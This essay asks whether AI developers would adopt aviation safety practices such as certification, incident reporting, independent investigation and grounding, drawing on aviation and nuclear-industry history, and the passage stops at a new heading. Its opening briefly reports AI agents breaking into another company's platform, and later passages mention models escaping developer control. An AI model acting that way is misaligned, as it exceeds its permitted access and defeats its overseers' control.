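# Whether the technology sector has the will to adopt aviation-style safety practices for AI

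## What would count as the will to adopt aviation's safety practices?

Commercial aviation became very safe through practices that people outside an airline can check. Authorities certify aircraft before they carry passengers, crews report accidents and near misses, independent bodies investigate crashes, airlines pool their safety data, and aircraft types that prove dangerous stop flying. It is an open question whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would adopt comparable practices without a law requiring them, and in 2026 those companies' own leaders brought it into the news. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US authority that certifies aircraft. In September, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, cited the FAA and the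 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, as models worth copying, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). By then, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and publicly accused the large companies of gambling with people's lives. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AI safety was the main talking point on the opening day of the conference where Altman spoke.

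A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, known as weights, that turns an input such as a typed question into an output. The developer sets the weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust them little by little over weeks or months to improve the outputs. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, so it can mistakenly delete a file or enter someone else's server.

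An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, or what it tends to do. Developers write and publish two kinds of documents about these tests. In a safety framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a system card, published with a particular model, the company reports that model's tests and known risks.

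### Seven practices and their counterparts

The table sets seven aviation practices beside the nearest thing in AI. Several of the counterparts exist only as proposals.

| Practice | In aviation | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Certification before use | An authority approves a design before it carries passengers | Tests by an outside assessor, with a power to block the release |
| Mandatory accident reporting | Operators must tell the authorities about accidents | Prompt reports to government of serious incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company |
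| Confidential near-miss reporting | Pilots report their own lapses without punishment | A protected channel through which a developer's staff report lapses to an outside body |
| Independent investigation | A body separate from airline and regulator looks for causes | An inquiry that neither the developer nor its regulator controls |
| Flight recorders | Instruments record every flight | Logs of each step an agent took, safe from later alteration |
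| Shared data | Airlines pool what they learn about hazards | Developers pool incidents and test results through a common body |
| Grounding | A dangerous aircraft type stops flying until someone fixes it | The developer halts a training run, delays a release or withdraws a model |

Certification fits AI less neatly than the table suggests because a model, unlike an aircraft still being designed, might cause harm during training. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) identifies dangers in development as well as in use, since a system could escape its developer's control or be stolen and used to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A check just before release would come too late to prevent either. Amodei's proposal concentrates on deployment. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power in four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons,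 loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks), and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. He would also require security for model weights and prompt reporting of safety incidents.

Near-miss reporting depends on what happens to the person who reports. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) describes the American scheme, in which a pilot who admits a mistake receives immunity, the report goes into a database that anyone can search, and NASA publishes the trends. Investigation also depends on who is in charge of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the European Union's rules on AI incidents would work better if reporting were separate from liability and independent authorities investigated. Aviation keeps the airline, the regulator and the investigator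 in different organisations. Without that separation, according to *Beyond Training*, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Recording an AI agent looks easier, since it already works through text and commands that a computer can store. *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* (Murdick and Vogel, April 2025) compares such records to an aircraft's black box. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, could serve as the industry's body for shared data. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) gives the forum recommendations based on the history of voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power.

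A developer can ground a model that runs on its own computers by withdrawing it, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

### Two versions of the proposal

The comparison with aviation predates the accidents of 2026 and at first addressed different worries. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?*, a 2022 article that gives its author's opinion, not the Forum's, opens with wrongful arrests after facial recognition and sexual harassment in virtual reality. It recommends that AI teams take training like crew resource management, which teaches flight crews to speak up and share decisions. That training grew out of a 1978 crash near Portland, Oregon, in which ten people died after the crew failed to make the pilot understand that fuel was running low. The article also recommends one licence for people who build AI and another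 for the officials and managers who use it, as well as a confidential database where AI professionals could raise ethical concerns. A separate database would take reports from users and others affected by the technology.

These licences would be issued to people. In aviation, both mechanics and aircraft need certificates, but the article proposes an equivalent only for the mechanic's certificate. It does not require anyone to test a model before release or withdraw one afterwards, which are the practices most likely to cost a developer money.

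In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (The Conversation, October 2024), James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, puts data at the centre of his case. For much of its history, he writes, aviation learned from crashes. Investigators found the cause and manufacturers added a remedy, such as an alarm for pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear. About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began. In 1997 industry, labour and government organisations formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members search for the precursors of accidents in flight data and in anonymous reports that carry no penalty. They decided early on that airlines would share what they knew about safety and not compete on it.

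Higgins thinks AI companies are at a stage that aviation has already passed. Nearly all of them take some precautions, but they appear to do so individually and mostly after something has gone wrong. He wants an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team that includes companies, regulators and academics. Every AI interface would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers to both the company and the joint body. The joint body could also collect data from AI systems and analyse it for threats.

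Higgins wrote that the risk of dying on a US airline had been "almost zero" for five years. Daleo recounts in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* that three months later, in January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The collision ended a run without major airline fatalities since 2009, but a run that long still supports Higgins's larger point.

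The harder problem for his plan is that some dangers arise where users can't see them and so can't press a report button. If a model slips out of its developer's control during training or internal testing, the joint body would hear of it only if the developer chose or was required to report it.

### A test of will

Chief executives can praise aviation's methods without giving anything up, so only a company's conduct can show that it has the will to adopt them. That conduct counts only if the company gives something up for it, outsiders can verify it, and it continues when a rival gains from doing less.

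To adopt these practices, a frontier developer may have to give up something other than money. It may have to release a model three months late, let competitors read a record of its failures, or accept an assessor with the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's would let the government block a deployment, so the company would no longer have the final say, whereas OpenAI's would not give its outside evaluator that power.

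Still, a company gives up little by proposing a law until the law passes, and it risks even less if the law is unlikely to pass. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic might even benefit from its proposals. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply with them. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports both the accusation and Amodei's reply that the company tries hard to write proposals that slow the frontier developers and favour smaller ones. He points to exemptions for firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Whatever the motive, support for a rule begins to count when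 the rule, or the campaign for it, has hurt Anthropic in some way, for instance by delaying one of its own models.

Good conduct most easily fails the test when outsiders cannot verify it. Altman told the September conference, "The world should trust we are going to do the right thing," according to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*. Passengers do not have to take an airline's word, because independent inspectors have looked at the aircraft. In a paper on auditing, Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. A company could therefore halt a training run at great expense and earn no credit if only its own staff could see that the run had stopped. It can reduce this problem by opening its records to an assessor who is free to publish. *Look to the Skies*, an essay from November 2026, notes that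 some developers have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as staff.

The condition about rivals is the most demanding, and perhaps the most open to dispute. Altman complained at the same conference about companies that say "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible". Under that policy, a developer's caution ends when a competitor's does. There is a real argument for the policy, though, because a developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one and leave the public no safer. Airlines dealt with this problem by agreeing not to compete on safety.

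A conditional promise deserves some credit if the company gives something up to help bring the condition about, for example by opening its records first and inviting the others to follow. A company that only names the condition and waits has not shown any will. Observers can judge persistence only months after an announcement, once a rival has released a stronger model or dropped a safeguard.

### Who or what forced the conduct

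Conduct that passes the test may still have an outside cause. The conduct is unforced if the company acts without an outside threat, pressured if the company responds to political, legal or public pressure, and compelled if a law or a court requires it.

According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. From outside, this looked something like grounding an aircraft, and it hurt the company. But Anthropic's compliance with an order does not show what it would have done without one.

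Conduct under pressure is harder to interpret, because motives mix and companies seldom admit to fear. Timing is the best available guide. A developer that invites an inspector before anything has gone wrong acts more freely than one that does so in the week after a break-in, when legislators are asking questions. The later invitation protects people just as well while it lasts, but it gives less reason to expect that the inspector will still be there once attention has moved elsewhere. Voluntary and pressured conduct overlap in aviation too. The FAA belongs to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, so the airlines that volunteer their data do so with their regulator taking part.

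### Unwilling or unable

A developer may also not adopt a practice because nobody knows how to do it. Certification is the clearest case. Under DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). That is about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous running. AI regulation has no comparable measure, partly because DO-178 requires proof that a system performs its intended function under all foreseeable conditions, and a general-purpose model has no single function and accepts any request a user can type.

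Aviation engineers have the same trouble when they put neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, into aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of methods for certifying machine learning in which no single method was sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical proof of a program's behaviour, monitoring while it runs and limits in its design each met only some of the objectives.

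Other gaps are institutional. Much of what Amodei's or OpenAI's scheme would need does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations competent to assess a model. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that policymakers will have to build much of it. *Look to the Skies* points out that firms that want to audit models have no globally recognised benchmark to audit against. A developer also cannot create an independent investigator by itself, because a body it set up and paid for would not be independent.

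Inability is only a partial excuse, though. A developer needs no scientific discovery to keep logs, report accidents, protect employees who admit errors, or stop. And an aircraft maker that cannot show its design is safe fails certification and may not carry passengers in it, however honest its efforts.

The industry's harshest critics apply that rule to AI without exceptions. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI developers with air traffic controllers and finds the developers not "even mildly cautious or rigorous". It adds that caution would not be enough, because AIs are "grown rather than crafted" and humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling an AI far more capable than people. If that is correct, a willing company would stop. Altman says that some accidents are unavoidable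 with a new technology and that the industry should learn from each of them. He told his audience that learning quickly from small accidents might spare AI anything as bad as a plane crash. The two sides disagree over whether the accidents will stay small enough to learn from, and aviation's history cannot settle this, because no single crash ever put everyone at risk. A practical way to tell whether a developer is unwilling or unable is still to see if it holds back a model that it cannot show is safe.

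## Did aviation adopt its safety practices willingly?

### A request for federal rules

American aviation companies asked the federal government to regulate them. By the mid-1920s the United States was one of the few countries without a national policy on civil aviation, and anyone with an aircraft could fly in the same airspace as the first airlines. The FAA's biography of the country's first aviation regulator, *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, reports that people with commercial interests in air transport pushed for safety standards. According to the FAA's history of its origins, industry leaders believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* lists the obstacles the young airlines faced, including a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and no proper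 network of airports and marked routes.

Downs considers it not quite accurate that aviation was, as then Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover put it, "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Manufacturers distrusted one another, the aviation lobby often could not agree on a position, and several bills died in Congress. The law passed only after President Coolidge came under political pressure. Billy Mitchell, an outspoken Army general, blamed the government for the loss of a Navy airship and a seaplane, and his allies in Congress wanted a single department for all civil and military flying. Coolidge wanted something cheaper and appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. It heard 99 witnesses, reported in little more than a month and recommended a bureau within the Department of Commerce.

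Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The act made the government responsible for the airways and their beacons and gave it the power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. MacCracken, a lawyer who had campaigned for federal rules and written much of the House bill, became head of the new Aeronautics Branch. His first regulations, issued that December, required licences for aircraft flying between states or abroad and for their pilots and mechanics. Anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine.

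The industry made its request largely by choice, since the companies were not trying to head off a harsher law. The request also cost them little, and they got lighted airways at public expense and a government licence that could reassure passengers and investors. The rule they asked for would bind everyone, whereas an airline that paid for its own inspections in 1925 would have had an expense that careless competitors avoided, and few passengers could have told the difference.

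### Certification and grounding

The manufacturer of a new type of aircraft uses drawings, calculations, ground tests and test flights to show the authority that the design meets the airworthiness rules, and the authority then issues a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the manufacturer needs new approval for any significant change. Type Certificate No. 1 went to the Buhl Airster C-A3. Once the regulations took full effect in 1927, interstate commercial operators had to comply whether they wanted to or not.

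An authority can ground an aircraft type by suspending its certificate, which is a permission to fly. An early grounding followed the 1931 crash of a Fokker airliner that killed the football coach Knute Rockne. The Aeronautics Branch usually kept its findings about crashes to itself, but the national mourning that Johnson describes made that difficult this time. That May, the Branch suspected the Fokker's wooden wing and barred the type from carrying passengers until inspectors had examined the aircraft.

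Airlines have also grounded aircraft on their own initiative. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the island of Elba, and the British airline BOAC took its Comets out of service. Engineers modified the parts they suspected, and BOAC resumed flights in March with the government's agreement. About two weeks later another Comet fell into the sea. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate only after this second crash, and investigators used tests in a water tank to trace the failures to metal fatigue in the cabin. BOAC's first decision to ground its Comets was expensive and largely its own, so it counts as evidence of will, but the airline resumed flights before anyone knew why the aircraft had failed.

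American regulators acted under outside pressure in 1979, after a DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. An association of airline passengers went to court to force a grounding, and the FAA then suspended the DC-10's type certificate for about five weeks.

### An accident board outside the regulator

The 1926 Act made one department responsible for both promoting aviation and explaining its crashes. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the department's Bureau of Air Commerce, which succeeded the Aeronautics Branch, had to find the cause of an accident even if that meant embarrassing itself or an American company. In 1938, Time reported, the bureau's experts met to explain the apparent structural failure of a new Lockheed that had crashed near Bozeman, Montana, killing ten people. The bureau had tested and approved the aircraft shortly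 before.

Pressure for a separate board came from Congress and from pilots. After a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, a Senate inquiry heard five days of almost unanimous condemnation of the bureau, Time reported. According to *Accident Investigation*, published by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the bureau kept the pilots' union out of investigations, saying the union was not an interested party. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a three-member Air Safety Board, free from pressure by industry or government, and its first appointee was ALPA's vice-president.

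President Roosevelt abolished that independent board in 1940. Accident investigation went to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules and regulated the airlines' business. Time reported that airline men had found the old supervision "hard-boiled but good". It also noted that there had been four fatal accidents since the change, after 15 months without an accident. Four crashes are too few to show that the reorganisation did harm, but the airlines' reaction suggests that they had come to value an investigator they did not control.

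Congress restored the independence of accident investigation in stages. It set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation and removed it from the department in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that no agency could investigate properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from the others. An operator must notify the board of an accident immediately. Investigators establish the probable cause and make recommendations, but the board cannot order anyone to follow them. Even so, recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 recommendations the board has closed across all forms of transport.

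The board has about 400 employees for some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, so it relies on expertise from the companies involved. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the terms. The FAA is always a party to the investigation. The board chooses the others, often the airline, the manufacturer and the unions, and admits only people with technical knowledge, never those in legal or litigation positions. Parties help gather facts and check the factual report. They may submit their own view of the cause for the public file, but they take no part in the analysis and cannot address the board at the meeting where it decides on the final report.

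Companies have their own reasons to take part in inquiries. The Los Angeles Times (1999) noted that access to an inquiry can help an airline prepare its defence against lawsuits from victims' families. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the board, judged that the arrangement works well in most circumstances despite inherent conflicts of interest. Cooperation is weak evidence of will, because a company that stayed out would leave others to supply the facts about its aircraft.

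Investigators also rely on flight recorders, which pilots did not always want. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet crashes, built a prototype cockpit recorder in the 1950s, and Australian pilots objected that it would spy on them. In 1958 the US government began to require large airliners to carry instruments that recorded height, speed and heading. Australia made voice recorders compulsory after a crash at Mackay killed 29 people in 1960.

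### Reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in a storm. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and flew into a mountain. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines' pilots.

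The airline, United, had also told the FAA that the wording of the instructions confused its crews. *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes Linda Connell, a former head of the reporting system that grew out of the crash, as saying that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and had received no reports after six months. A pilot who reported a mistake would have been admitting it to the agency that writes aviation's rules and punishes those who break them. An earlier attempt at cooperation had also left bad feeling. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an FAA study of near collisions whose participants came to believe that the agency had withheld the data from them and had manipulated or omitted some of it. ALPA told the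 FAA that any reporting system would need someone else to receive the reports.

NASA was suited to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because it already employed researchers on human error and had no power to punish pilots. The FAA agreed to fund the system and NASA agreed to run it. Aviation organisations recommended it to their members after the FAA accepted some changes, such as keeping the names of airlines out of the database. ASRS began work on 15 April 1976.

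A report comes in on a form with a strip that identifies the sender. Staff first check whether it describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it, with the sender's name, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the NTSB. They also pick out anything urgent, and an analyst may phone the sender for details. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it to the sender as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Staff delete anything else that might identify the people involved and add the report to a database that analysts search for trends. When reports point to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can act on it. One early alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet.

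The sender also gets limited immunity, which is narrower than a general pardon for pilots who own up. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
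- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

Much of this comes from a 1979 dispute. At first, one report gave immunity to everyone involved in an incident. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, proposed to abolish the immunity and keep only the anonymity. He said the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. He added that at least one airline was handing out blank forms and telling its pilots to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

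The aviation groups admitted that some people abused the system but thought the abuse was minor compared with the value of the information. By their figures, which Eisenbraun reports, ASRS had received 16,000 reports in less than three years. More than 11,000 were about human error, and only about 3 per cent concerned enforcement. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that the agency itself was responsible for many of the blocked cases. In about 28 per cent of them, the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed, and in another 40 per cent its equipment or procedures were at fault. Bond settled for a compromise that protects only the person who reports.

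Pilots and other aviation staff now send more than 10,000 reports a month to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to AOPA, about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with infractions, so fear of punishment cannot explain those. People in aviation were willing to report once the regulator had given up some of its power to punish them, and railways and hospitals have since copied the approach. However, this is mostly evidence about the will of individuals rather than airlines, because a pilot who reports a lapse costs the airline little.

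### Shared data after a run of crashes

Competing airlines began to pool their analysis of hazards after a crisis. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. In February 1997 a White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) adopted that goal. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part in CAST, described its first decade in an account published by Flight Safety Foundation (2007). CAST had one chairperson from government and one from industry. Members sent officials senior enough to commit their organisations, and nobody could share sensitive data without its owner's consent. The group was voluntary, but members expected one another to support what they had agreed.

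CAST took one kind of accident at a time. Its first team studied ten crashes in which crews had flown sound aircraft into the ground. The team reconstructed the chain of events in each crash, looked for anything that might have broken it, and listed 106 possible remedies. An implementation team then asked whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, workable within airlines' operations, and achievable without a lengthy regulatory process. The best remedies became projects with named tasks, deadlines and costs. By October 2007 CAST had completed 40 projects and was working on 25 more.

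Matthews puts the resulting fall in the risk of fatal accidents at 73 per cent. CAST's analysts estimated this by scoring each project against a set of past accidents, so the figure depends partly on their judgement of what each project would have prevented. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, attributes a fall of 83 per cent to CAST's measures. The FAA's wording is safer because all these changes happened together and no comparable group of airlines went without them.

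CAST's work cost much less than it was expected to save. CAST put the cost to government and industry at $540 million over 13 years. It estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year, and that its plan would cut this to $32 per flight, saving more than $670 million a year. The team rejected recommendations that it thought would cost too much for the safety they added. That was sensible, but it means that CAST's record shows what companies will do together when safety pays and is little evidence of what they would do at a loss.

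Judging by its timing, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) began under pressure. It continued after the pressure eased, which is better evidence of will than its founding. Airlines were still taking part long after the crashes of the 1990s had left the news, and the older industry-government teams have since moved into a new U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

### What a crash costs

Airlines have more reason than most businesses to avoid disasters. They cannot hide a crash, and after one, insurers can raise premiums, courts can award damages, and passengers can choose another airline or not fly. Pilots may also die in a badly maintained aircraft, which helps to explain why their union pressed for independent investigation.

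Airlines have lost share value after fatal crashes, but far less than the crashes cost society. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988), compared airlines' share prices after fatal crashes with what the wider market would predict. It found an average loss of about 1 per cent, or some $4.5 million in 1985 dollars. It also found little or no effect on passenger numbers before the government freed fares and routes in 1978, and only weak evidence of one afterwards. *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989), found that share prices fell when the airline was to blame for a crash but showed no significant reaction when it was not.

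Insurance accounts for part of the gap, since it pays for the aircraft and compensates many victims' families. Investors may also have factored the risk of an occasional crash into the price they paid. Passengers may have reasoned that a single accident was weak evidence about an airline that had the same rules and inspectors as its rivals. If so, regulation reduces the penalty for the individual airline, and the greater danger to the business is that people lose faith in flying altogether, which no airline can prevent alone. This is an inference from the figures, but it fits what companies did in 1926, when they asked for rules that would bind everyone, and in 1997, when they agreed to work on safety together during what Matthews calls a crisis of public confidence.

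### The 737 MAX

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. Boeing's staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX, an old design that the company updated to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. New software could push the plane's nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

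A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, European authorities the day after, and the FAA a day after that.

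Boeing had strong incentives to prevent the 737 MAX crashes, which drew worldwide attention and cost it more than $20 billion. But those costs came years after the decisions that caused them, while the pressure to match Airbus was immediate. Certification did not make up for Boeing's lack of caution, because the company's own employees did much of the checking.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems of this kind, requires the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and penalizes supervisors who interfere with those employees. Congress kept delegation. Like the NTSB, the FAA still needs the manufacturers' engineers, but the NTSB does not let a manufacturer's staff write its conclusions.

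### Warnings before the 2025 collision

ASRS and CAST are both based on the idea that near misses reveal a danger before it kills anyone, and near Washington's Reagan National airport they did. After an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided there in January 2025, the NTSB examined records of earlier encounters. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

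On the helicopter route, a helicopter at the highest permitted altitude could pass only about 75 feet below an airliner descending to the runway that the jet was using. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, airline pilots received collision-avoidance alerts to take evasive action because of a helicopter at least once a month from 2011 to 2024. The FAA had this data but restricted helicopter traffic on the route only after the collision.

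In 1974, United Airlines' warning about an approach to Dulles Airport never reached TWA's pilots, and a TWA flight crashed on that approach. Before the 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport, close calls had been reported, but nobody with authority over the helicopter route acted on the reports. Pilots and airlines had been willing to supply the data, so the failure was mainly the government's, since it ran both the airspace and the helicopter. The independent National Transportation Safety Board could publish the number of close calls after the collision, but it had no power to close the route beforehand.

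### Competition, engineers and regulators

Some observers see aviation as proof that competition can improve safety. Will Hunt's 2020 study *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* examined how competitive pressure had affected aviation's use of AI. Its publisher, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, reports that Hunt interviewed experts from across the industry and found limited evidence of a race to the bottom, in which companies cut precautions to get ahead of one another. It says he also found some evidence of a long, slow race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer or at least to meet higher standards. Gupta (2020), summarizing the study, describes the merits of introducing AI first where a failure would not be critical, as in route planning or predicting when parts need maintenance, and moving on to flight control later.

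Hunt's finding concerns an industry that already had certification, an accident board and decades of shared standards. A company that rushed AI into its flight controls would have had to get it past a regulator. The study therefore doesn't show whether aviation companies would have been as patient without one. The 737 MAX gives reason for doubt, because competition with Airbus encouraged Boeing to hurry in the area where the regulator had left much of the checking to the company. Gupta also notes that trade depends on countries accepting one another's flight safety, so a manufacturer that wants to sell abroad has a commercial reason to meet the standards governments set.

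Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who long led Meta's AI research, argues that engineers, not regulators, made jet engines reliable through decades of careful refinement. He also argues that nobody could have written useful safety rules for jet airliners before jets existed. He is right that engineers did the work, and airlines had their own reason to want reliable engines because they lose revenue when one breaks.

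The United States had been certifying aircraft for twelve years when the first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so its civil jet engines were developed under a regulator that could refuse to approve them. The rules of 1926 did not need to cover jets, because they established that someone outside the company would check aircraft, and later officials could change what was checked. The engineers and officials who advised Hoover before the Air Commerce Act of 1926 had similarly argued that the country should start legislating even though its first law would not be perfect.

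Engines were also only one part of the safety problem. When CAST chose its first targets in the 1990s, the most deaths came from loss of control in flight, accidents during approach and landing, and crews flying airworthy aircraft into the ground. The remedies included training, standard procedures and better cockpit warnings, and identifying them required accident reports from several countries.

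From 1953, American rules kept most twin-engined airliners within an hour's flying time of an airport in case an engine failed. As engines improved, manufacturers and airlines pressed for a longer limit, since two engines burn less fuel than three or four. In 1985 the FAA began to allow flights up to two hours from an airport if the type's engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours of running. Airlines had every reason to want engines that reliable, and engineers built them, but the airlines had to show the FAA that they met the standard before carrying passengers across the Atlantic on two engines.

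## Have other dangerous industries policed themselves?

American airlines have had a federal regulator since 1926, so their record gives only limited evidence of what companies do when they check one another. Nuclear utilities and chemical makers provide more evidence. Both industries already had to obey safety and environmental laws when disasters in 1979 and 1984 damaged their reputations, and companies in both set up programmes that went further than the law required.

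### Nuclear plants as hostages of one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Later that year US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and govern. The blogger Devanney points out that no law or executive order created it. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected reactors, and INPO began to inspect them as well. A description of INPO published by the NRC lists a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities.

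The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes four main INPO programmes, which evaluate every plant through periodic site visits, accredit training, analyse mishaps so that other plants can learn from them, and give plants direct help. Devanney, who dismisses the NRC's inspectors as paperwork pushers, writes that INPO sent experienced plant operators who knew where the problems were.

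The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations rates nuclear plants but keeps the ratings within the industry, where other chief executives see them. These executives meet several times a year, and all must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The head of a badly run plant faces people who understand the criticism and could suffer from the next accident. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

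The executives' interest in one another's plants is partly financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, a large enough accident at one plant can require the owners of all the others to pay extra premiums. Devanney also says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory.

Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), called his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. A serious accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against every plant, so even a well-run utility had reason to care about the others. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that Rees thought INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees also called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission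 (NRC) a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Nobody can say precisely how much safer INPO made the plants. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit for 40 years of improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that such programmes are hard to assess in industries with few companies, because almost all of them tend to join at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison.

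INPO began under pressure, but it has lasted. In May 2026 the NRC published its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which it prepared jointly with INPO.

### A chemical programme without penalties

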